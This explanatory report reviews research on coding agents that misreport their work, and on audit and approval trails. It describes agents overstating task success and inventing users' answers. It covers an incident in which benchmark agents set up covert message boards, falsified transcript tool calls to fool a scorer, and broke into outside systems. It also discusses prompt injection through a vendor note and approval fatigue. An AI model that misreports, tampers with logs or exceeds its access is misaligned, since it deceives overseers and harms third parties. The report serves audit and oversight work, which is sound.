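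F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the log has 20 actions and the model lists four, all correctly, then P is 1, R is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33. The average F1 was 0.202. The researchers describe this as recovering about a fifth of the log, but if every listed action is correct, an F1 of 0.2 means the model recovered only a ninth of the actions. The model also had to identify only the kind of action, not the file or command involved. However, the researchers told it not to add steps that a competent agent would probably have taken, so an experienced developer might infer more.

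Agents' reports left out about as much when the work went well as when it didn't. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an auditor can't treat a short report as a sign of trouble.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

Coding agents often state a plan before they start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a plan, a log and a report for 2,327 sessions, and reduced each to a sequence of action kinds. They then compared the sequences by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of actions that appears in both in the same order, ignoring gaps. This gives two measures:

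Divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / (length of plan)

Repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / (length of report)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one and never runs the tests, but reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1/3. Both reported steps appear in the plan and only one appears in the log, so repair is (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5. A positive repair score means the report resembles the plan more than the log.

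The median repair score was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the score rose as agents diverged further from their plans (correlation 0.55). Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and closer to the abandoned plan when agents departed furthest from it. This matters because auditors most need an accurate report when an agent has departed from its plan.

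Both measures use the same log, so they may exaggerate this drift. A log with few kinds of action will match both the plan and the report poorly, which raises both scores. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the result, but that does not rule out this explanation. A report can also follow the order of the plan without containing a false statement.

Some reports in the sample were plainly unsupported. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no push command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusion about how common such claims are, because their automatic judge's labels agreed poorly with human labels.

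### How often reports contain unfaithful claims

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) judged by hand whether agents' reports were faithful. They randomly selected 500 SWE-chat sessions, took one report from each where they could, and kept the 435 reports that described work. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records before it, and another checked the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than the records established.

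Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24% of their sample. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Most individual claims were faithful. The accuracy figures for FaithDetector, their checking tool, imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims used to test it were unfaithful. The researchers could not settle every claim, so they may have missed some unfaithful reports. They present 37.24% as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

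Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims to learn what kinds of false claims agents make. Users had challenged each of these claims, and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Several cases involve a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to a shared project.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the user's pull request had not changed. |
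| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported 14 pending items. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for an app's silence, though its evidence did not single out that component. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was already in a pull request, which had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. |

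The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category. They cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted, so obvious failures, such as a feature that does not work, are probably overrepresented.

In many of these cases, the agent had done real work but claimed a result that the work didn't establish. The agent that reported "Done" had passed 225 tests and pushed its changes. An auditor who checked the log for those actions would find them, but would have to open the pull request to discover the error. The invoice agent could make the same mistake by reporting that a supplier had received €48,200 when the bank had only accepted the payment for processing.

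These results concern whether agents' reports are true, not whether their stated reasons for acting are faithful. None of the four categories covers those reasons. Even the faulty technical explanations are about why software behaved as it did.

### The cost of sorting out a false report

Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases in which users challenged a report. Sorting out the problem took a median of three further user turns and 5.6 minutes. The averages were higher, at 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases were long. A tenth took more than about 32 minutes.

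The time covers only the agent's responses and tool runs. It understates the delay to the user because it excludes the time they spent reading, testing and writing the next message. But it includes finishing work that the agent had wrongly reported as complete, much of which somebody would have had to do anyway.

Correcting the record could also require changing project files. After the user questioned the count of 14 to-do items, the agent recounted the files and found ten. It had already written the wrong number into a project file, so it had to correct that file through a pull request. If the user had not asked, the next person or agent to read the file would have started from the wrong number.

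### Misreporting that developers complained about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger set of 20,574 sessions, with 5,785 from SWE-chat and 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports developers' conversations with coding agents. It looked for misalignment episodes, which it defined as breakdowns that became visible when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work.

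GPT-5.4 read each session and listed possible episodes, with quotations as evidence. It then reviewed the list and discarded episodes that the quotations did not support, which left 16,118 of 29,896. Two human experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. GPT-5.4 also labelled what had gone wrong in each episode.

Inaccurate self-reporting was the third most common label, applied to 22.58% of the episodes (about 3,600), after violations of a developer's explicit instructions (38.33%) and misunderstandings of what the developer wanted (26.95%). An episode could have several labels.

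In one case, a developer asked an agent to recheck every part of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten parts were complete. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

This method cannot detect false reports that the developer believed or errors that the developer fixed without comment. The 22.58% figure is therefore the share of developers' complaints that involved misreporting, not the rate of false reports.

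Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while the share labelled as inaccurate self-reporting rose. That share could have risen because other problems fell faster, so false reports may not have become more common. The rise also wasn't statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analysed agents in code editors and agents on the command line separately. Misreporting made up a larger share of episodes on the command line than in code editors, and command-line sessions were concentrated late in the period, so the changing mix may explain part of the increase.

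### Why the figures do not conflict

The headline figures of 9.4%, 37.24% and 22.58% have different denominators.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Actions mentioned in the final report | All actions in a session | 9.4% on average |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 435 sampled reports | 37.24% |
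| Tang and colleagues | Episodes involving inaccurate self-reporting | 16,118 episodes that developers objected to | 22.58% |

Suppose an agent makes 59 tool calls and writes a report with four claims. Three are true and match three different calls, and the fourth is false and matches none. The report mentions 5% of the actions. Yang and colleagues would count the whole report as unfaithful. Tang and colleagues would count an episode of misreporting only if the developer objected. If the developer also complained about two unrelated problems, misreporting would account for one of the session's three episodes.

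A brief report can also be entirely true. If the invoice agent writes "Paid the 12 invoices due this week", it may leave out 80 routine lookups that no reader needs. The same sentence would be seriously incomplete if the bank had first refused one payment and the agent had split it to get around the approval limit. The omission measure gives the lookups and the refusal equal weight.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares how well a reader can answer questions about the state of the task from the agent's reports and from its execution record. This test may suit audits better. Under it, an agent could omit every routine lookup from its reports without penalty if the reader still learned what remained undone.

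### Shared sessions and outside evidence

The three studies have overlapping data, so they do not confirm one another independently. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took all their sessions from SWE-chat, as did Yang and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues took more than a quarter of theirs from it. To find cases for their four categories, Yang and colleagues also started from 1,221 episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, so any bias in that labelling could affect both studies. Claude models dominate SWE-chat, so its results may not apply to agents that run on other models.

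A fourth study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), found very different rates of overselling in two sets of sessions. Overselling means giving the user a materially better impression of the work than the evidence supports. The research lab Transluce had Claude Opus 5 look for it, and Opus 5 found it in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions but in only 5.7% of 3,627 sessions from the lab itself. The SWE-chat rate is close to the 37.24% that Yang and colleagues found by hand, although their figure counts reports rather than sessions. The users, tasks and models may all have differed between the two sets, so a firm cannot assume that either rate applies to its own agents.

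Transluce classed 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions as severe. In one, an agent had to ask the user product questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up answers to the questions, saved them as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user then asked where the answers had come from. An auditor who read only the saved file would have found a detailed record of decisions the user had not made.

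In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) provide evidence from outside SWE-chat. They confirmed 547 safety failures among problems users had reported on the public issue pages of coding tools. Of these, 86 involved an agent claiming to have done or investigated something without evidence that it had, 53 involved forged evidence such as fake logs, and 50 involved false assurances about flawed or unchecked work. The groups can overlap.

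In one incident, a developer told an agent to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely claimed to have undone the change. Complaints like this one show that false reports also occur outside SWE-chat, but not how often, because people seldom complain about accurate reports.

### Work other than coding

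There appears to be no comparable study of real agent sessions in finance, procurement or health care. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to repeat their analysis on other kinds of computer work, but one candidate collection, GUI-Odyssey, recorded only actions and screen positions, so it had no reports to compare with the actions.

Much less evidence is available on agents doing work other than coding. *CARE* (2026) describes a real customer-service conversation about a charge for an order that was never confirmed, in which the agent looked up an order from the wrong merchant. After the customer corrected it, the agent wrote that the customer meant a different order, but the confirmation card it sent still showed the old one. This shows that an agent's words and actions can disagree outside coding, but a single case can't be used to estimate how often they do.

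*Agents for Everyone* (2026) analysed 153 sessions in which biology curators, who maintain scientific databases, used Claude Code at a workshop. It identified failures in 75 sessions, but that figure covers agent failures in general, not just false reports.

Other evidence comes from simulations. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tested voice agents on 3,300 simulated phone calls and documents 27 cases in which an agent said that an action was complete, or that something was true, when its tool records did not support the claim. The false-success rates Advani measured in customer service also came from simulated customers.

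Misreporting rates from coding sessions may be too high or too low for other work. A developer can often run a program minutes after reading the agent's report and see it fail, as many users in these studies did. An accounts clerk who reads that an agent checked a delivery note may not discover that the report was false until the goods fail to arrive. But the firm can check payments against its bank statements, while there may be no outside record for checking a claim that new code handles every case. To learn how often its own agent misreports, a firm would have to check every claim in a random sample of the agent's reports.

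## Case reports of altered, missing and unread records

A random sample of ordinary sessions can show how often agents misreport their work, but it will probably miss rare and serious failures, such as an agent falsifying its own log. Most evidence about those failures comes from reports of single incidents. These reports can show that a failure is possible and how someone found it, but not how common it is, because people investigate only the incidents they notice and would miss an agent that altered its record without leaving a sign.

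One of the most detailed reports concerns OpenAI agents that in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

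Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass the test. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they discovered they could leave messages in an internal store of software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated this way between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

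Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's run, including its tool calls, their results and its reasoning trace.

The agents tried to alter these records because they misunderstood how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified weaknesses. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag.

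### Falsified tool calls

Using a narrow definition, Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in the data expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other tampering with the scorer.

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent falsified one or more tool calls, so the transcript differs from what happened. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the falsified calls the investigators found were small tests like this one, and easy to spot. Where agents explained their interest in tampering, they wrote about deceiving the automated scorer, not people.

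Many agents also edited log files inside their own working environment. The edits did not affect the transcripts, which a separate system recorded. But that system could record only the results it received, and some agents had interfered with the software that ran their commands and returned the results. Dai and colleagues had deliberately created similar false entries by programming a harness to change test results. Signing the entries would not have helped in either case, because they were already false when the system recorded them.

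The agents could falsify new entries. Many also tried to erase or rewrite old ones, but the investigators found no case in which an agent succeeded. The steps an agent took to prepare a falsification also appeared in its transcript. If the invoice agent faked a check of the delivery note this way, an auditor could find the preparation in the full log, but not in a log that contained only invoices, approvals and payments.

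A few agents also wrote false descriptions for people to read. One submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". The clearest attempts to deceive people that the investigators found were aimed at Hugging Face and other hacking targets, not OpenAI's staff.

### OpenAI's account of the tampering

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. In it, OpenAI says that it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but that none affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues, however, found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different copy, but OpenAI does not say which logs it means. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check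 its claims.

The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) repeats OpenAI's account, describing the models' attempts to erase or modify their logs as unsuccessful. That fits the attempts to rewrite old entries, but the article does not mention that agents succeeded in falsifying new ones.

### What the 7% figure counts

The 7% figure for falsified logs comes from the 1,300 transcripts, which were from agents that had used the message board or shown signs of taking part in the intrusion. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and Wijk and colleagues did not have the other transcripts, so they could not measure how often tampering occurred among all the agents.

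Many of the agents also worked under unusual conditions, with impossible tasks, very large budgets and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's commercial products have. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, using its commercial coding harness and instructions could cut agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure on this test to less than 1% of its previous level. That result concerns break-ins, not tampering with records.

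The 96 cases were not independent either. At least a dozen agents helped develop the methods and shared them on the message board, where nearly a hundred others copied them. The figure therefore reflects a few discoveries that spread quickly. A firm might see dozens of such cases within days if its agents share a workspace, or never see one if they cannot communicate.

The 7% figure is a minimum for the sample, because the model the investigators used to search the transcripts for falsified calls missed several cases they already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board. More skilful tampering would have been harder to find. The investigators argue that if any agent had hidden its tampering completely, they would expect to have seen cases of intermediate skill too. This is reasonable, but the search that found no intermediate cases also missed some simple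 ones.

### Evidence selected by the company under investigation

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They asked for data, and OpenAI decided what to supply.

| Visit | Data from OpenAI | What the investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts, later about 285, and eventually the full message board | They could not draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts | These covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
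| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of them already supplied | The combined set was nearly complete, and some tool calls were falsified |

OpenAI had collected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, Wijk and colleagues picked messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. For 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they found only three transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced 25% of them to a transcript.

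Financial auditors use the same completeness test when they start from a bank statement and look for each payment in the company's log. It worked here because the agents had left a second record of their activity on the message board.

For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied the transcripts that contained the message board's address. The investigators could then trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the combined set, and 93 of them to the exact action.

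They found the falsified tool calls only on this third visit. They had received more transcripts and designed a new search for tampering, so it is unclear which made the difference. But the original plan was a single two-day visit, and a report based on that visit would have missed the tampering.

OpenAI also set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July. These dates excluded the May training runs, when agents first used message boards, and most of the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which lasted until 19 July. By agreement, the investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's internal investigation, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

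OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

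In an audit under AS 1105, the transcripts would count as information produced by the company. The investigators tested the transcripts' completeness well, but for accuracy they relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that nothing had been redacted.

The investigators could not rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They therefore could not test experimentally why the agents acted as they did, and their account of the agents' motives depends on reasoning traces and messages.

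### Missing times and missing activity

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and evenly spaced the actions between those moments.

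To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. The known times tended to occur close together, so the test is weak evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without a known time.

This precision was enough to reconstruct an attack that lasted several days, but it would not be enough for every audit. The invoice agent submitted its payment at 14:05, three minutes after the manager's approval. If both times were estimates that could be off by five minutes, an auditor could not tell whether the approval came before the payment.

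Some activity was missing altogether. The agents' isolated environments sometimes reset themselves, which wiped the latest part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it. One agent later found messages on the message board that it did not remember sending. Other transcripts seemed to stop early. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

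The resets also made it harder to rule out deliberate deletion. Some agents tried to trigger a reset to remove evidence from their transcripts, and a successful attempt could have erased its own record. The investigators think none succeeded during the period they studied, because the message board showed a long series of failures.

Agents could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had already gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators think it unlikely that they did, since they had little reason to, but cannot rule it out. The investigators could have checked if OpenAI had regularly deposited fingerprints of the board with an outside party.

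### Investigators who relied on an AI model

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so people could read only small parts of them. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the searching and counting to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models involved in the incident. They write that they could not otherwise have done an investigation of this size in the time they had.

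These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with some serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent's summary of the malicious change labelled as network diagnostics did not make clear that the label was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but they were not confident that they would have caught one.

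The audit therefore depended on the kind of agent-written report that other studies have found unreliable. The investigators could check individual examples, such as the "SPOOFTEST" result, by reading the transcript. The totals, such as the 20% of agents interested in tampering, are less certain because they depend on thousands of judgements by the model, and people checked only some of them.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

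OpenAI had evidence of a problem well before the attack. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents and identified the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

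On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed the package store. Staff investigated the next day and found that somebody had taken over the system with administrator rights. They fixed the weakness and rebuilt the store, which also cleared the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July problem did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. The company connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it. Better logging would not have prevented this delay, because staff had already seen the relevant evidence, but what they learned in May and June did not reach the people who decided to resume testing.

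OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of reasoning traces. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI reached that conclusion after the breach, when it already knew what behaviour to look for, so it is weak evidence that the system would catch a new kind of problem.

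In another case, the unread record was on a public website. Fortune (2026) describes a report by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, which found that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki, as a message board for about two months.

### Missing traces in the Australian case

One of those wiki messages later became evidence in an investigation of agents that had visited Australian government websites. On 21 June, an agent had asked on the wiki for Australian prescription data. A wiki administrator deleted the page, but a copy survived on another site. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) used the copy in *Rogue Agents Investigation* to show what the agent had been trying to find.

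Majid and her colleagues at Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, spent 48 hours examining public traces of OpenAI agents' activity between March and September 2026. The agents seem to have started with ordinary research tasks, such as collecting health statistics, and looked for ways around their restrictions when they could not get the data. Some reached unreleased test versions of websites.

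As far as the investigators know, all the data those test sites returned was public. But some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out from public evidence alone that the agents had accessed sensitive data. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, puts the number of targeted sites at 55.

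It is also unclear whether the agents meant to hide anything. Asymmetric could not determine this, although the headline in The Straits Times presents a cover-up as the report's finding. The newspaper reports that the agents opened private accounts on a web service, which concealed their searches, and created temporary email inboxes, including one set to delete itself after 48 hours. But a temporary inbox is also a convenient way to receive a registration email. To judge intent, an investigator would at least want the agents' reasoning traces, which are not among the public traces that Asymmetric examined.

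Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that agents broke into a Medicare data portal in June but did not access individuals' medical records. The Australian government learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened, and OpenAI has apologised for not notifying it promptly. Evidence can be lost during such a delay, because a website's owner has no reason to keep logs past their normal deletion date until it knows that something went wrong.

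## What studies of human reviewers show about approval trails

An approval trail is supposed to show that a person with the right authority looked at an action and agreed to it. To rely on the trail, an auditor needs to know that the agent did what the person approved, which depends mostly on system design. The auditor also needs some reason to think that the person reviewed the request before approving it. Software can't guarantee that, but several recent studies have measured how well people review agents' work.

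### What an approval record has to contain

For the €48,200 invoice, a usable record has five parts.

| Part of the record | Content for this payment |
|---|---|
| Exact action and parameters | One payment of €48,200 to the supplier's account ending 4471 |
| Approver's identity and authority | The manager's own login, with a role that allows approval of payments above €25,000 |
| Time of the decision | 14:02 |
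| What the approver saw | The agent's summary and any documents shown with it |
| What the system then executed | €48,200 sent to the account ending 4471 at 14:05 |

Suppose an email arrives at 14:03, apparently from the supplier, with new bank details. The agent updates the account number and submits a €48,200 payment to an account ending 9902. The trail contains the manager's genuine approval, and the amount, supplier and invoice all match it, but the money goes to a stranger.

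The firm can prevent this by binding the approval to the action's parameters. At 14:02, the approval software hashes the approved action, including the full account number, and stores the hash, say 9b3e. At 14:05, the payment gateway hashes the call it is about to send. The new account number produces a different hash, c70d, so the gateway blocks the payment and requires a new approval. This check covers only the fields in the hash, so a hash of the amount and invoice number alone would still have matched. It also fails if the account number changed before 14:02, because the manager would then have approved the fraudulent account. The manager could have caught that only by comparing the number with the supplier's old one.

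The action a user approved has to be compared with the actual request just before the request is sent. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a web page that shows the right recipient while the user reads and approves a payment, then rewrites a hidden field as the browser submits the form. Its remedy is to record the recipient and amount at approval and compare them with the request as it leaves the browser.

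An approval must also expire once the agent has used it. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, a reviewer can issue a one-use permit that must match the exact operation and its arguments. An attempt uses up the permit even if the tool fails, so a retry needs a new approval. This is inconvenient, but a payment tool can report an error after the bank has accepted the money, and a retry could then pay twice.

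Common agent frameworks often lack these protections. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) examined their built-in approval functions. For eight of them, it could measure whether the executed action had to match the approved one. Three passed, one passed partly and four failed. LangGraph and Agno, for example, execute whatever parameters are in the run's saved state when it resumes, so anyone with access to that state could change the account number after the manager approves. In five cases, rewinding a run and resuming it executed the approved action again, which would pay the supplier twice on one approval. These results describe the functions as documented, and developers may use them in safer ways.

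### Authority that passes through several agents

The clerk's agent might hand the payment to a second agent that deals with the bank. An auditor then has to trace the authority for the payment from the clerk through both agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose an architecture in which each handover leaves a record of who delegated authority, to whom, for what and within which limits. In their architecture, a subagent receives narrower authority than the agent that called it, and nobody in the chain may remove or reorder earlier entries.

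Authority can also change during a task, so the architecture keeps an ordered record of every grant, approval, restriction, withdrawal and expiry. Suppose the payment agent may normally pay up to €25,000, and the manager approves one payment of €48,200 at 14:02. If the manager withdraws that approval at 14:04, a payment at 14:05 is unauthorised, even though the trail contains a genuine approval of that exact payment.

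None of these records helps if the agent can write the approval itself. In the session Transluce described, an agent invented answers to its own questions and saved them as the user's decisions. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's records of itself can be useful but cannot prove to an outsider that an event happened. If the manager denied approving the €48,200, the firm could not show whether the manager had clicked or the agent had written the entry. The approval should therefore go straight from the manager's account to the gateway, using credentials the agent does not hold. *aiAuthZ* authenticates the human sender of every message, which blocked impersonation attempts that rules about actions alone missed.

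### What reviewers catch

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of the approval screen matters by having 80 volunteers approve or refuse actions proposed by an agent. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

In one scenario, a user tells the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The firm allows both the tool and the recipient, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

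| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact parameters added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further improvement from the last step, from a log to a statement of the action's effect, might be due to chance. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a 20-minute session where half the requests were unsafe. A manager who sees one fraudulent payment a year would probably do worse.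 An auditor should still give more weight to an approval from a screen that showed the account number and the agent's earlier steps than to one based on a one-line summary.

A better display can also make reviewers more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

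In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and often accepted wrong results. One participant believed the agent had put three items in a shopping cart because the log recorded three, although the cart held two. The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between summary designs, so the comparison is rough.

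The third study extended the better design by linking each requirement and assumption to evidence in the agent's record. Each of the 12 participants used both this interface and the original one. With the new interface, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% and confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60 on a seven-point scale. With so few participants, both differences could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose most when participants accepted a wrong answer, from 3.64 to 4.82.

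The interface may have contributed to this false confidence, because it put a green tick beside any requirement the agent's record listed as met, even if it wasn't. An approval screen filled with the agent's claims would have the same flaw. Hossain and colleagues avoided it by showing the tool, file and recipient logged by a separate recorder instead of the agent's description.

Confidence was also a poor guide in a larger laboratory study. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the available checks. The programmers knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they resolved just 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

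The time they spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also rated their checking as somewhat more thorough when they succeeded. It would therefore help if approval records included the time the request appeared on the manager's screen as well as the time the manager clicked. A two-second approval of a payment with three attached documents is hard to defend as a review, though a request left open for ten minutes may only mean that the manager was away from the screen.

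Interviews help explain why people miss so much. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched agents work. Afterwards, they spot-checked the output, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. They also read the agent's plan as a description of what it had done. That last shortcut is risky. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that an agent's report tends to resemble its plan more when the agent has departed from the plan, so the report may not reveal the departure.

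Some reviewers took shortcuts, but one developer said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of agents' work. Their interviews show which shortcuts people use, but not how many errors reviewers miss as a result.

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers at one company use a coding agent for a single task. The engineers paid close attention while planning but less once the agent started working, and two looked away from the screen. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the finished script had. With four people and no comparison group, the study illustrates a decline in attention but can't show how common it is.

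### Approval fatigue in deployed products

Anthropic has published the most data on approvals in everyday use. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's earlier finding that users approved 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

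A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers aren't reading the requests. If one request in a hundred should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and one who never reads them approves 100%. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to plant requests that a careful reviewer would refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request during a coding session. Partway through the session, the test software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated check, which it wanted to promote as the alternative, blocked 89% of the same commands.

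The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so 13.6% may be too low for developers protecting their own files. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Even so, a fall from 17% to 5% is what approval fatigue would produce. This is a serious problem for an auditor, because late approvals look the same as early ones in the trail.

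Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that program to run.

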